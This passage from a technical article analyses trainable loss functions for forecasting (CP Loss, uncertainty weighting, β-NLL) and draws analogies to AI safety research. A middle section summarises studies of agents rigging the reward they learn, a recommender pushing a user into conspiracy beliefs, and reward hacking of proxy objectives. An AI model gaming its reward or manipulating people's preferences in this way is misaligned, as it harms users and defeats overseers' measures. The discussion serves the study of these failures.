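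They also tried plain absolute error as the training loss on ETTh2. This gave a lower test MSE than MSE training in all 20 combinations of backbone and horizon. It achieved most of RI-Loss's improvement with four of the backbones and about half of it with iTransformer. Anyone claiming a gain from a trainable loss should include this baseline, which takes one line of code.

A frozen loss is the sensible default. A held-out objective is worth using when there is plenty of data and good reason to think the right weighting depends on the backbone. Adversarial weighting suits people who care about the worst channel. Joint training without an anchor or penalty is the hardest to justify, because the signal that trains the weights contains no information about whether the forecasts are improving.

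### Learning a standard while optimizing for it

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions to maximize a reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximize it.

The running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to choose and treats the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1.

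Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then pick the career by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, meaning that the expected reward function depends on what the agent does. A process is unriggable if

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any point in the interaction. Here $h$ is the complete history of actions and observations, and $R$ is the reward function that the process derives from it.

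Now suppose instead that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. The stronger property, uninfluenceable, requires that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ is the environment. The reward function then depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. The example has this property if the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled.

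Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds, in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough. When it isn't, an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions. If it does, each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

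A riggable process can even lead the child to a choice that scores lower under both reward functions. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score under either one. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more under each reward function, the banker's and the doctor's.

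They also trained agents on a small grid, with money one step above the start and a stethoscope one step below. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but the reward function stayed an even mix of the two careers until the agent asked. The agent learned to take the money without asking, which earned a nominal reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 but only −0.1 by the correct standard.

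Their remedy is to use the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward will be written in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximize what would have been written had it never been turned on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother. She would have answered "doctor", so the agent with this remedy went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

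The remedy requires a lot of work in advance, because someone has to define the default policy and the learning process precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests reading the definitions as statements about cause and effect. Uninfluenceable would mean roughly that the agent has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable that its effects average out to zero. The independent coin tosses fit this reading because switching parents changes the career whenever the parents disagree, but equally often in each direction.

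A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language summary of the paper, raises a more serious objection, that a reward can be protected from influence and still be a bad standard. If the reward function counts a person's smiles and nothing can change it, the process that "learns" this reward is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the person drugs that cause smiling.

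In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where the standard really does change, because a system can influence what people want. In their example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first push scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the best policy over more than two steps is always to push. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

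### How far this applies to forecasting

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss forecasting, so applying their work here is an analogy. The backbone corresponds to the agent, the learned loss to the reward function, the forecast errors that train the loss module to the parents' answers, and the fixed metric to the correct reward.

The analogy works well for explaining what determines the weights. Under joint training, a backbone with errors of 1 and 4 ends up with all the weight on one channel, while a different backbone with errors of 4 and 1 on the same data ends up with all of it on the other. The weights therefore depend on the backbone as well as the data, as in a riggable process. *Time-o1*'s transform does not depend on the backbone, so it corresponds to an uninfluenceable process that learns a fact about the data.

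But a forecaster usually can't change the outcomes. Tomorrow's wind doesn't depend on today's forecast, although traffic might if drivers act on it. Ordinary gradient descent also ignores how the backbone's new errors will later affect the loss weights, because each backbone update treats those weights as constants. Instead, the loss module's own updates move directly towards whatever measure gives the lowest loss. This setup most closely matches the agent that writes its own reward in the envelope.

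Forecasting also avoids the hardest part of Carroll and colleagues' problem, which is that there is no agreed standard for choosing between Bob's old and new preferences. In forecasting, a fixed metric provides the standard in advance.

A riggable loss isn't always harmful in forecasting. Adversarial weights depend on the backbone's errors as much as jointly trained weights do. But under joint training the system as a whole minimizes the smaller of the two errors, while under adversarial weighting it minimizes the larger. Some people would accept the larger error as a measure of accuracy, but hardly anyone would accept the smaller.

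A counterpart to the counterfactual remedy is to set the loss module using the errors of a fixed reference forecaster and then freeze it. Statisticians do something similar in feasible generalized least squares, where they fit a model with plain squared error, estimate the noise from its errors, and refit with weights based on that estimate. Suppose the reference forecaster repeats last week's values and has an MSE of 2 on the easy channel and 6 on the hard one. Weights inversely proportional to these errors are 0.75 and 0.25, and they stay fixed as the backbone trains.

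The objection about smiles applies to forecasting too, because a poor rule for setting the weights can produce a bad loss even when the backbone has no influence on them. If we chose the weights to minimize the reference forecaster's weighted error, they would again be 1 and 0, and the loss would not measure error on the hard channel.

### Gaming a fixed measure versus moving it

Most work on reward hacking concerns a different problem, in which the measure is imperfect but fixed. With $w$ fixed at 0.9, errors of 1 and 4 give a loss of 1.3. If the backbone then fits the easy channel better and the hard one worse, reaching errors of 0.5 and 6, the loss falls to 1.05 while the plain average error rises from 2.5 to 3.25. When joint training moves the weights, the loss can fall from 2.5 to 1 with no change in the forecasts. In a real run both can happen, as the weights shift first and the forecasts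 for the down-weighted channel then get worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition for the fixed case. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is not hackable because it never reverses the true order, although it sometimes gives equal scores to policies whose true rewards differ.

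This reassuring case depends on having only a few possible choices. They prove that when policies can vary continuously, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all the same. The same reasoning applies to weighted channel errors that can vary freely. Even with mildly unequal weights of 0.6 and 0.4, errors of 0 and 5.2 give a lower loss than errors of 1 and 4 (2.08 against 2.2), although their plain average is higher (2.6 against 2.5).

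By this definition, almost every reweighted loss is hackable, including ones that lower MSE on new data. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-built proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

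That pattern is easier to recognize on a plot when the proxy loss is fixed than when it changes during training. Early stopping can limit the gaming of a fixed loss, but a changing loss needs a constraint to keep it from drifting.

A weaker definition is more useful for judging a finished system. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy that is best under the proxy has a lower true reward than a reference policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of total commute time and the reference policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that its learned reward function isn't hackable relative to the reference policy.

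The natural baseline for a learned loss is the same backbone trained with plain MSE and tuned just as carefully. If the backbone trained on the learned loss has a higher held-out error than this baseline, the learned loss did harm, however far the training loss fell. This test works whether the learned loss is fixed or changes during training, and it doesn't reject a loss merely because it could rank some pair of forecasts wrongly.

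## A filter trained jointly with the forecaster

CP Loss is the clearest published case of joint training. It gives each channel a filter that trains on the same loss as the backbone. Zha and colleagues released it in January 2026, and the signal-processing conference ICASSP accepted it. The filter has no held-out objective and no penalty, so it probably drifts, but the way CP Loss splits the forecast error should keep the loss from falling below plain MAE.

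The name is short for channel-wise perceptual loss. Image researchers often compare two pictures after transforming them, because pixel-by-pixel MSE poorly reflects how different the pictures look to a person. Zha and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasting. They argue that fixed transforms, such as the Fourier transform in FreDF, can't adapt to a particular dataset, so they make the transform trainable.

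### How the filter splits a series

The filter handles each channel separately. At the first level it takes four steps:

1. It halves the resolution, so a horizon of 96 hours becomes 48 values.
2. It applies a kernel of five trainable weights, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of that value and its neighbours.
3. It restores the original resolution, which gives a smoothed copy of the series.
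4. It subtracts the smoothed copy from the series, which leaves the fine detail.

The 48 values from step 2 then go through the same steps at the next level. A three-level filter produces four components, which are three sets of details and the final coarse series. The loss is the sum of the MAEs between each component of the forecast and the matching component of the observed values. Each channel has one kernel, so the module has only 1,605 trainable weights for ECL's 321 channels.

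The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler version with one level and one weight $w$ in place of the five. This version halves the resolution by averaging pairs of hours, then restores it by using each value for both hours in its pair. The example below uses $w = 1$ and a forecast that is 2 kilowatts too low in the first hour and correct in the others.

| | Series | Detail | Coarse series |
|---|---|---|---|
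| Observed | 24, 27, 30, 29 | −1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 25.5, 29.5 |
| Forecast | 22, 27, 30, 29 | −2.5, 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 24.5, 29.5 |
| Difference | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| MAE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, twice the plain MAE. Filtering the error (2, 0, 0, 0) directly would give the same bottom rows, because the filter is linear and applies the same weights to the forecast and the observations. Any constant that the kernel adds cancels in the subtraction, so the loss depends only on the forecast error.

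This design descends from the Laplacian pyramid, an image-processing method with a fixed blurring filter. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) uses it to generate images from coarse to fine. The pyramid repeatedly blurs and shrinks an image, keeping the smallest image and the difference between each larger image and an enlarged copy of the next smaller one. Enlarging the smallest image and adding back the differences, level by level, recovers the original exactly. This works however badly the blur is chosen, because the differences contain whatever the blur gets wrong. CP Loss also has this property, which matters a great deal once the blurring weights are trainable.

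### Why the loss cannot fall below MAE

We worked out the derivation in the rest of this section from Zha and colleagues' description of the filter. They don't analyze how joint training can affect the loss.

Let $e$ be the forecast error and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the successively coarser versions of it that the filter produces over $n$ levels. Let $U$ stand for restoring the resolution by copying each value twice. The details are $d_1 = e - Ue_1$, then $d_2 = e_1 - Ue_2$, and so on. The loss is

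$$L = \mathrm{MAE}(d_1) + \dots + \mathrm{MAE}(d_n) + \mathrm{MAE}(e_n).$$

Rearranging the definitions gives back the error:

$$e = d_1 + U d_2 + \dots + U^{n-1} d_n + U^n e_n .$$

The MAE of a sum is at most the sum of the MAEs, and copying every value twice leaves an average unchanged. So

$$\mathrm{MAE}(e) \le L$$

for every possible setting of the kernel. With all the kernel's weights at zero, the coarse series vanish, $d_1$ is the whole error, and $L$ equals MAE exactly.

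With this filter, the training loss can be higher than the forecasts' MAE on the training data but never lower, however far the filter has drifted. A training loss of 0.3 therefore means an MAE of at most 0.3 on that data. The jointly trained channel weights gave no such upper limit on the average error.

Each series is the sum of its own components, so the bound would hold even with a nonlinear kernel, or with separate kernels for the forecast and the observations. With shared weights, a perfect forecast scores zero, and the bound ensures that no other forecast does.

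Minimizing $L$ over both the backbone and the filter therefore gives the same lowest value as minimizing MAE over the backbone alone. If training reached the true optimum, CP Loss would be a more complicated way to train on MAE. Any benefit specific to CP Loss has to come from the path that training takes.

### Which way the filter drifts

In the one-weight version, take the error (2, 0, 0, 0) again and leave $w$ free. The pair averages are (1, 0), so the coarse series is $(w, 0)$ and the detail is $(2-w, -w, 0, 0)$. For $w$ between 0 and 2,

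$$L = \frac{(2-w) + w}{4} + \frac{w}{2} = 0.5 + 0.5w .$$

Moving $w$ from 1 to 0 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.5 without changing the forecast. The slope is 0.5 throughout, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes 200 steps to do this.

This drift can hide a forecast that is getting worse. Suppose $w$ has fallen to 0.2 and the error has grown to (3, 0, 0, 0). The loss is now 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9, which is lower than the initial 1, but the MAE has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Metric gaming is therefore still possible, although the lower bound limits it. For the three-level version with $w = 1$ at the start, the loss is at most four times the MAE, so it would have to fall by more than a factor of four before we could be sure, from the loss alone, that the MAE had fallen.

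The drift changes how heavily the loss penalizes jagged errors. Over eight hours, an error of 8 in a single hour and an error of 1 in every hour both have an MAE of 1. With the three-level filter at $w = 1$, the first scores 4 and the second scores 1, because the isolated error appears in all four components and the even one appears only in the last. At $w = 0$ both score 1. So early in training, such a loss would penalize isolated misses heavily, and the extra penalty would fade as the weight shrank.

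The real kernel has five weights and is applied at several levels, but the same tendency holds. Suppose we shrink all five weights by 1%. At the first level, the coarse series shrinks by 1%, and the detail's MAE grows by at most the MAE of the part removed from the smoothed copy. The loss on the coarse series, which is never less than its MAE, falls by at least that amount. The same argument applies at each further level. So shrinking all the weights by the same proportion never raises the loss, whatever the forecast errors are, and plain gradient descent with small steps can't increase the kernel's overall size. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, so they may not follow this exactly.

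The kernel doesn't always have to reach zero. When the errors in a pair have the same sign, the loss is flat over a range of $w$. This range is 0 to 0.5 for the error pair (3, 1) and 0 to 1 for (1, 1). Only uneven errors push the weight further down. This conflicts with the design's purpose. Zha and colleagues want to stop the backbone from smoothing over jumps in volatile channels, but errors are likely to be most uneven in those channels. Under plain gradient descent, their kernels would shrink fastest, and they would be the first to lose the extra penalty on isolated misses.

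With skewed data, the drift also changes the best forecast. At $w = 1$, the one-weight filter matches the sum-and-difference filter from the earlier two-hour demand example, up to a factor of one half. As $w$ falls to 0, the best forecast in that example moves from (5, 5) to (0, 0).

Zha and colleagues argue that joint training "compels the filter to learn representations that are explicitly useful for the forecasting task". But the kernel's gradient reflects only how the loss scores the current errors, which is the usual limitation of joint training. They don't report the filter's initial weights or how they change during training, so we can't tell how far the filter moved in the published runs. Logging the kernel's size during training would be enough to check for drift.

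The paper contains one piece of indirect evidence. Zha and colleagues varied the number of scales from one to five on two datasets and two backbones, and forecast error fell as they added scales. If the kernel had stayed near zero for most of training, every component after the first would have been close to zero, and the extra scales would have contributed almost nothing. So I'd tentatively guess that the filter stayed well away from zero for long enough to matter. The reported gains don't settle the question, because the paper compares CP Loss with MSE training but not with MAE training, which CP Loss training should approach according to the derivation.

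### Removing one safeguard at a time

The lower bound depends on keeping both the coarsest component and the subtraction. Someone simplifying the code could easily drop either. The table gives the loss of the one-weight version for an isolated error and for a constant error.

| Version | Error | Loss at $w=0$ | Loss at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Complete | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
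| Without the coarsest component | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the coarsest component | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Without the subtraction | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Without the subtraction | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Without the coarsest component, the loss at $w = 1$ ignores any constant bias, like the earlier filter that computed hour-to-hour changes. Joint training now increases $w$, because the loss from the constant error is $1 - w$ and the loss from the isolated error doesn't depend on $w$. Forecasts are often biased early in training, and that bias would move $w$ towards 1. Once $w$ reaches 1, the backbone receives no gradient for correcting the bias.

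Adding levels narrows the range of errors that go unpenalized but doesn't eliminate it. With three levels and $w = 1$, any error that is constant within each block of eight hours adds nothing to the loss. A 96-hour horizon has 12 such blocks, and the forecast could be wrong by a different amount in each. Someone could plausibly make this mistake by copying code for Laplacian losses on images, which sometimes returns only the detail levels.

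The same blind spot appears in a loss with no trainable parts. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting needs Cross Variable Loss*, penalize differences between the errors of different variables, for example between two traffic sensors. If every forecast is off by the same amount, all the differences are zero. They therefore combine the difference term with ordinary MSE, which they call an "absolute anchor":

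$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\, L_{\text{differences}} .$$

With a constant error of 2, the MSE is 4 and the difference term is 0, so the loss is $4(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ were trained on this loss, it would rise to 1, removing the MSE anchor and bringing the loss to 0. Ding and colleagues choose $\alpha$ on validation data, keep it strictly below 1, and never train it. I think that, as a general rule, an anchor's weight shouldn't be trained on the loss that contains the anchor.

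Dropping the subtraction does more damage. The components are then the smoothed copy and the coarse series, both proportional to $w$, and the loss for (2, 0, 0, 0) is $w$. Joint training takes $w$ to zero, which is complete collapse because the loss is then zero for every forecast error. Even before $w$ reaches zero, the errors (1, −1, 0, 0) give zero loss because their pair averages are zero.

People who learn transforms for signal processing have long known about this. In their problem, a transform $T$ should turn the data $X$ into a code $Z$ that is mostly zeros, and *Kernel Transform Learning* (2019) points out that simply minimizing the mismatch between $TX$ and $Z$ has the useless solution $T = 0$, $Z = 0$. The standard remedy adds a penalty proportional to

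$$\lVert T\rVert_F^2 - \log\det T ,$$

where the first term is the sum of the squared entries of $T$. The logarithm grows without limit as the determinant approaches zero, which keeps $T$ at full rank. The squared term is there because the logarithm on its own would reward making $T$ ever larger.

For a single weight the penalty is $w^2 - \ln w$. Adding it to the collapsed loss gives $w + w^2 - \ln w$, which is lowest at $w = 0.5$, so the weight no longer goes to zero. But the loss would still miss the error (1, −1, 0, 0), because averaging the pairs removes it before the weight is applied, and the penalty applies only to the weight. The penalty has to apply to the whole transform from error to components to ensure that no error is missed.

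*$\ell_0$ Sparsifying Transform Learning with Efficient Optimal Updates and Convergence Guarantees* (2015) adds that the two terms together control the transform's condition number, the ratio between the most and least it can stretch an error. For a squared loss, the square of that ratio is the factor $b/a$ by which the loss must fall to guarantee a fall in squared error. In practice, the transforms learned with both terms had condition numbers very close to 1, and those learned without the squared term performed poorly in applications. A designer who prefers a free-form filter to CP Loss's subtraction could use this penalty, but the resulting loss would be close to plain squared error, which limits what the filter can add.

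CP Loss needs no penalty to avoid collapse, but nothing in it keeps its kernel acting as a smoother. At $w = 0$, the component that is supposed to hold only the finest detail holds the entire series. To encourage smoothing, *Wavelet Policy* (2025), which trains a similar multi-scale split to imitate expert demonstrations, penalizes the difference between each coarse series and a moving average of the series one level up.

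The equivalent term for the building's meter would compare the coarse series of observed readings with their pair averages, 25.5 and 29.5. Setting $w$ to 0 would then raise this term by about 27 on the original scale and lower the forecast error by 0.5. Rescaling the data would change these numbers a lot. Still, the term is calculated from observations, so it doesn't weaken as the forecasts improve, and the backbone can't affect it.

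### Upsampling, scaling and a raw-error term

Zha and colleagues don't specify how the filter halves and restores the resolution, so a reader applying the lower bound to the released code should check three things there.

**Upsampling.** The bound requires an upsampling step that doesn't amplify. Copying meets this condition, and so does linear interpolation if each coarse value's contributions to the fine series add up to two. Inserting zeros between the values loosens the bound but leaves it valid. An upsampling step with trainable weights can break the bound. Suppose the step multiplies by 10 and $w$ is 0.1. For the error (1, 1, 1, 1), the coarse series is (0.1, 0.1), the smoothed copy is again (1, 1, 1, 1), and the detail is zero. The loss is 0.1, while the MAE is 1. If the multiplier can grow without limit, the loss for a constant bias can get arbitrarily close to zero.

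The halving step doesn't affect the bound, but it does affect how much an error counts at each hour. If the code keeps every second value instead of averaging pairs, then at $w = 1$ an error of 2 scores 1.5 in the first hour and 0.5 in the second. The pyramid of Denton and colleagues avoids most of this difference by blurring before it discards values.

**Scaling.** The derivation assumes that the code averages each component over its own length. If the code instead pooled all the values and summed their absolute errors, the shorter coarse series would contribute less to the loss. With three levels, a constant error of 1 over eight hours would give a loss of 8 at $w = 0$ and 1 at $w = 1$, so joint training could reduce the loss from this bias by a factor of eight. Requiring the kernel's weights to be positive and sum to 1 would fix $w$ at 1 in the one-weight version, and the loss for (2,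 0, 0, 0) would stay at 1 until the forecast changed. A five-weight kernel could still change shape under this constraint but not shrink overall.

Scaling the terms of a loss can make its value a less reliable measure of forecast accuracy, even when the filter is fixed. *DBLoss* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the forecast and the observations into trend and seasonal parts with an exponential moving average whose smoothing factor is set in advance. The two parts sum to the original series, and the loss scores both. To keep either part from dominating, *DBLoss* multiplies the trend error by the ratio of the seasonal error to the trend error, and treats that ratio as a constant when computing gradients.

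Their formula always rescales the trend error to nearly the same value as the seasonal error. If the seasonal error is 0.5, the loss is about 0.5 whether the trend error is 2 or 0.2. Gradients still push the trend in the right direction, but you can't tell from the loss curve whether the trend is improving. If a forecast were off by a constant, the seasonal error would be zero, so the ratio would be zero and the trend term would supply no gradient. Noise should prevent that in real training.

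The method evidently works well enough as a training signal. Qiu and colleagues used it to lower DLinear's average test MSE on ETTh2 from 0.470 to 0.409. Zha and colleagues report nearly the same drop for CP Loss, from 0.469 to 0.408. The experiments' settings may differ, but a gain of that size apparently doesn't require a trainable filter.

The published formula for CP Loss contains only the filtered components. If an implementation also adds plain MAE with a weight of 1, the loss for the errors (2, 0, 0, 0) falls from 1.5 at $w = 1$ to 1 at $w = 0$. The filter can then reduce the loss by a third instead of a half, and the loss can't go below twice the MAE. This adds little to the complete design, whose loss already can't go below the MAE. But a version without the coarsest component or the subtraction can fail to penalize a biased forecast, and the added term prevents this as long as its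 weight stays fixed.

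## Learned weights and the penalty that keeps them honest

CP Loss can't fall below the MAE because its components always add up to the whole error. A loss with trainable weights has no such guarantee. In the earlier examples, the weight moved to whichever hour or channel already had the smallest error, even when the weights had to sum to one. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) introduced a common remedy, a penalty that grows as a weight shrinks. The penalty prevents this collapse, but it also changes which forecasts get the lowest loss.

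### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues trained one network to label each pixel in a street photograph, separate individual objects and estimate depth. The losses for these tasks had different units and sizes, and the results depended heavily on their relative weights. They note that training the weights directly to minimize the weighted sum of the losses quickly drives the weights to zero.

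They derived their loss from a probability model instead. If the errors on task $i$ are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the negative log-likelihood is, apart from constants,

$$J = \sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right).$$

In forecasting, each task can be a channel, with $L_i$ as its MSE. (A full covariance matrix extends the same likelihood to correlated errors.) Gradient descent trains every $\sigma_i$ together with the backbone. Raising $\sigma_i$ lowers the weight $1/(2\sigma_i^2)$ on $L_i$ but raises the penalty $\log\sigma_i$.

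On a reduced version of the CityScapes street scenes, a network trained on pixel labels and depth had a validation depth error of 0.533 pixels with learned weights, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weighting tested. Depth error is a fixed metric, so the lower error means the forecasts improved.

### What is left to minimize

To see what this loss measures, hold the forecasts fixed and find the best $\sigma_i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i^2$ to zero gives

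$$-\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^4} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_i^2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma_i^2 = L_i .$$

Each variance settles at the channel's current error. Substituting this back leaves

$$\min_\sigma J = \tfrac12 \sum_i \left(1 + \log L_i\right).$$

The weighted errors now contribute exactly one half per channel, however large the errors are, so only the penalty changes $J$. The backbone therefore minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the errors, or equivalently their product. Halving a channel's error lowers $J$ by 0.35, whether the error falls from 8 to 4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

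| Errors in two channels | Weights $1/(2\sigma_i^2)$ | $J$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.125 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 0.25 and 8 | 2 and 0.0625 | 1.35 | 4.125 |

With errors of 1 and 4, the hard channel keeps a fifth of the total weight, whereas joint training without a penalty would leave it with none. But the loss depends on the product of the errors, so it falls if the backbone changes them from (1, 4) to (0.25, 8), even though the average error rises by 65%.

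For two channels with settled variances, the average error is at least $e^{J-1}$, because an arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean. Unlike CP Loss, this loss gives no upper limit on the error.

The trade arises only when the backbone can't improve every channel at once, which happens with real backbones. Because $J$ rises with each $L_i$, an unrestricted backbone would still forecast the mean in every channel, as it would under any full-rank quadratic loss.

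Sometimes people want this trade. If one channel is temperature in degrees and another is pressure in pascals, the average of their squared errors depends mostly on the units, but changing the units only adds a constant to $J$ and doesn't change the ranking of forecasts. The weighting also makes sense if the error of 4 is nearly all noise.

Letting the hard channel get worse is metric gaming if the fixed metric is average MSE over standardized channels, as in most forecasting benchmarks, and the channel's error rose only because its weight was low. Someone who values proportional improvements equally can report the geometric mean of the channel errors, which has no trainable parameters.

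A channel that is almost perfectly predictable, such as a stuck sensor, causes the most trouble. Cutting its error from 0.0001 to 0.000001 lowers $J$ by 2.3, enough to offset a hundredfold increase in another channel's error. A floor on the variances limits this effect. If $\sigma_i^2$ must be at least 0.01, reducing the stuck sensor's error from 0.01 all the way to zero lowers $J$ by only 0.5, which offsets less than a threefold increase in another channel's error.

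### Losses below zero

$J$ can be negative because $\log\sigma_i$ is negative whenever $\sigma_i$ is below 1. Errors of 0.2 and 0.4, which are ordinary on standardized data, give $J = -0.26$. The loss crossing zero does not mark any particular change in the forecasts.

The level of $J$ also depends on the units. Recording a building's load in watts instead of kilowatts multiplies every squared error by a million and adds 6.9 to $J$ for each channel. Percentage falls in this loss are therefore meaningless, as are comparisons of its level between datasets.

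Even within one run, the loss can fall without the forecasts becoming more accurate. If two channels have errors of 1 and 4 and both variances start at 1, the loss drops from 2.5 to 1.69 as the variances settle, with no change in the forecasts. After that, a further fall of 0.35 could mean that one error has halved, or that one has quartered and the other doubled. Distinguishing these cases requires logging each channel's error separately.

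### Slow weights and overfitting

The variances can take a long time to settle. In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) trained networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks. They started one set of runs with the usual equal weights and another with the final weights from an earlier run. The task losses were the same at the start, so the weights in the two sets should soon have agreed, but this took about 100 of the 400 epochs (passes through the training data).

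The formula gives the best variance directly, so the variance doesn't need to be trained. Kirchdorfer and colleagues computed each weight from the current loss and treated it as a constant in the gradient, which amounts to training on $\log L_i$. This did better than trained variances in four of seven combinations of dataset and network and worse in the other three, so removing the lag is evidently not enough to give consistently better results.

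Overfitting looks like the more serious problem. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, uncertainty weighting reached its best validation score after only about six epochs. Its average test error was 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal weights and 9.24% for a separate network for each attribute. The training loss fell nearly to zero for most attributes, and a few attributes received much of the weight.

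This may be because, in the reduced objective, an attribute's weight grows without limit as its training error approaches zero. Memorizing an easy attribute can then lower the loss more than learning a hard one. CelebA is a classification problem, but memorizing easy channels can lower the loss in the same way for a forecaster with hundreds of channels.

Their preferred method passes the inverse losses through a softmax with a temperature, which they chose using validation data. A higher temperature makes the weights more even. This method beat trained variances in all seven combinations and cut the CelebA error to 8.95%. In initial experiments, training the temperature by gradient descent gave worse results. I'd expect this because a lower temperature moves weight towards the smallest loss.

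Fixed weights chosen by grid search beat uncertainty weighting in four of the six combinations where a search was practical. The choice of method mattered less for stronger networks. On NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst methods was 13.0 percentage points with SegNet and 3.1 with the larger ResNet-101. This fits the derivation, since a more capable network requires fewer trade-offs.

### A variance for every input

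The network can also output a separate variance for each input, which gives the user an uncertainty range with every forecast. For a forecast $\mu(x)$ and outcome $y$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 \log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

and its gradient with respect to the forecast is $(\mu(x)-y)/\sigma^2(x)$. The weighting can now single out individual cases as well as whole channels. This should help when noise really does vary, as in the earlier example of a series with calm and volatile periods. But early in training a case may have a large error only because the backbone hasn't learned it yet.

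*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a feedback loop in cases with large errors. The predicted variance rises to match the error, which shrinks the gradient, so the backbone learns these cases more slowly and their error and variance stay high. Cases with small errors get small variances and increasingly large weights.

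The table gives the size of the gradient for two errors when $\sigma(x)$ matches the size of the error.

| Training loss | Error of 0.1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 10 | 0.5 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a sine curve with very little noise. A model trained with MSE reached the best fit within 100,000 updates. A model trained with the Gaussian likelihood still fit poorly after 10 million; it hadn't learned part of the curve and predicted a large variance there. The true curve minimizes the likelihood loss, but gradient descent didn't reach it.

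The β-NLL in the last row is their remedy. It multiplies each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}(x)$ and treats that factor as a constant in the gradient, so the gradient for the forecast becomes $(\mu(x)-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)$. At β = 0 the loss is the ordinary likelihood, and at β = 1 the forecast trains exactly as under MSE while the network still learns a variance. They recommend starting with β = 0.5.

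In a test on predicting how a sliding object moves, training with the likelihood gave a root mean squared error of 0.0192 on test data, compared with 0.0064 for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 for plain MSE. The network trained with the likelihood had assigned high variances to the most important cases in the dataset, which captured nontrivial physical interactions, and so treated them as noise.

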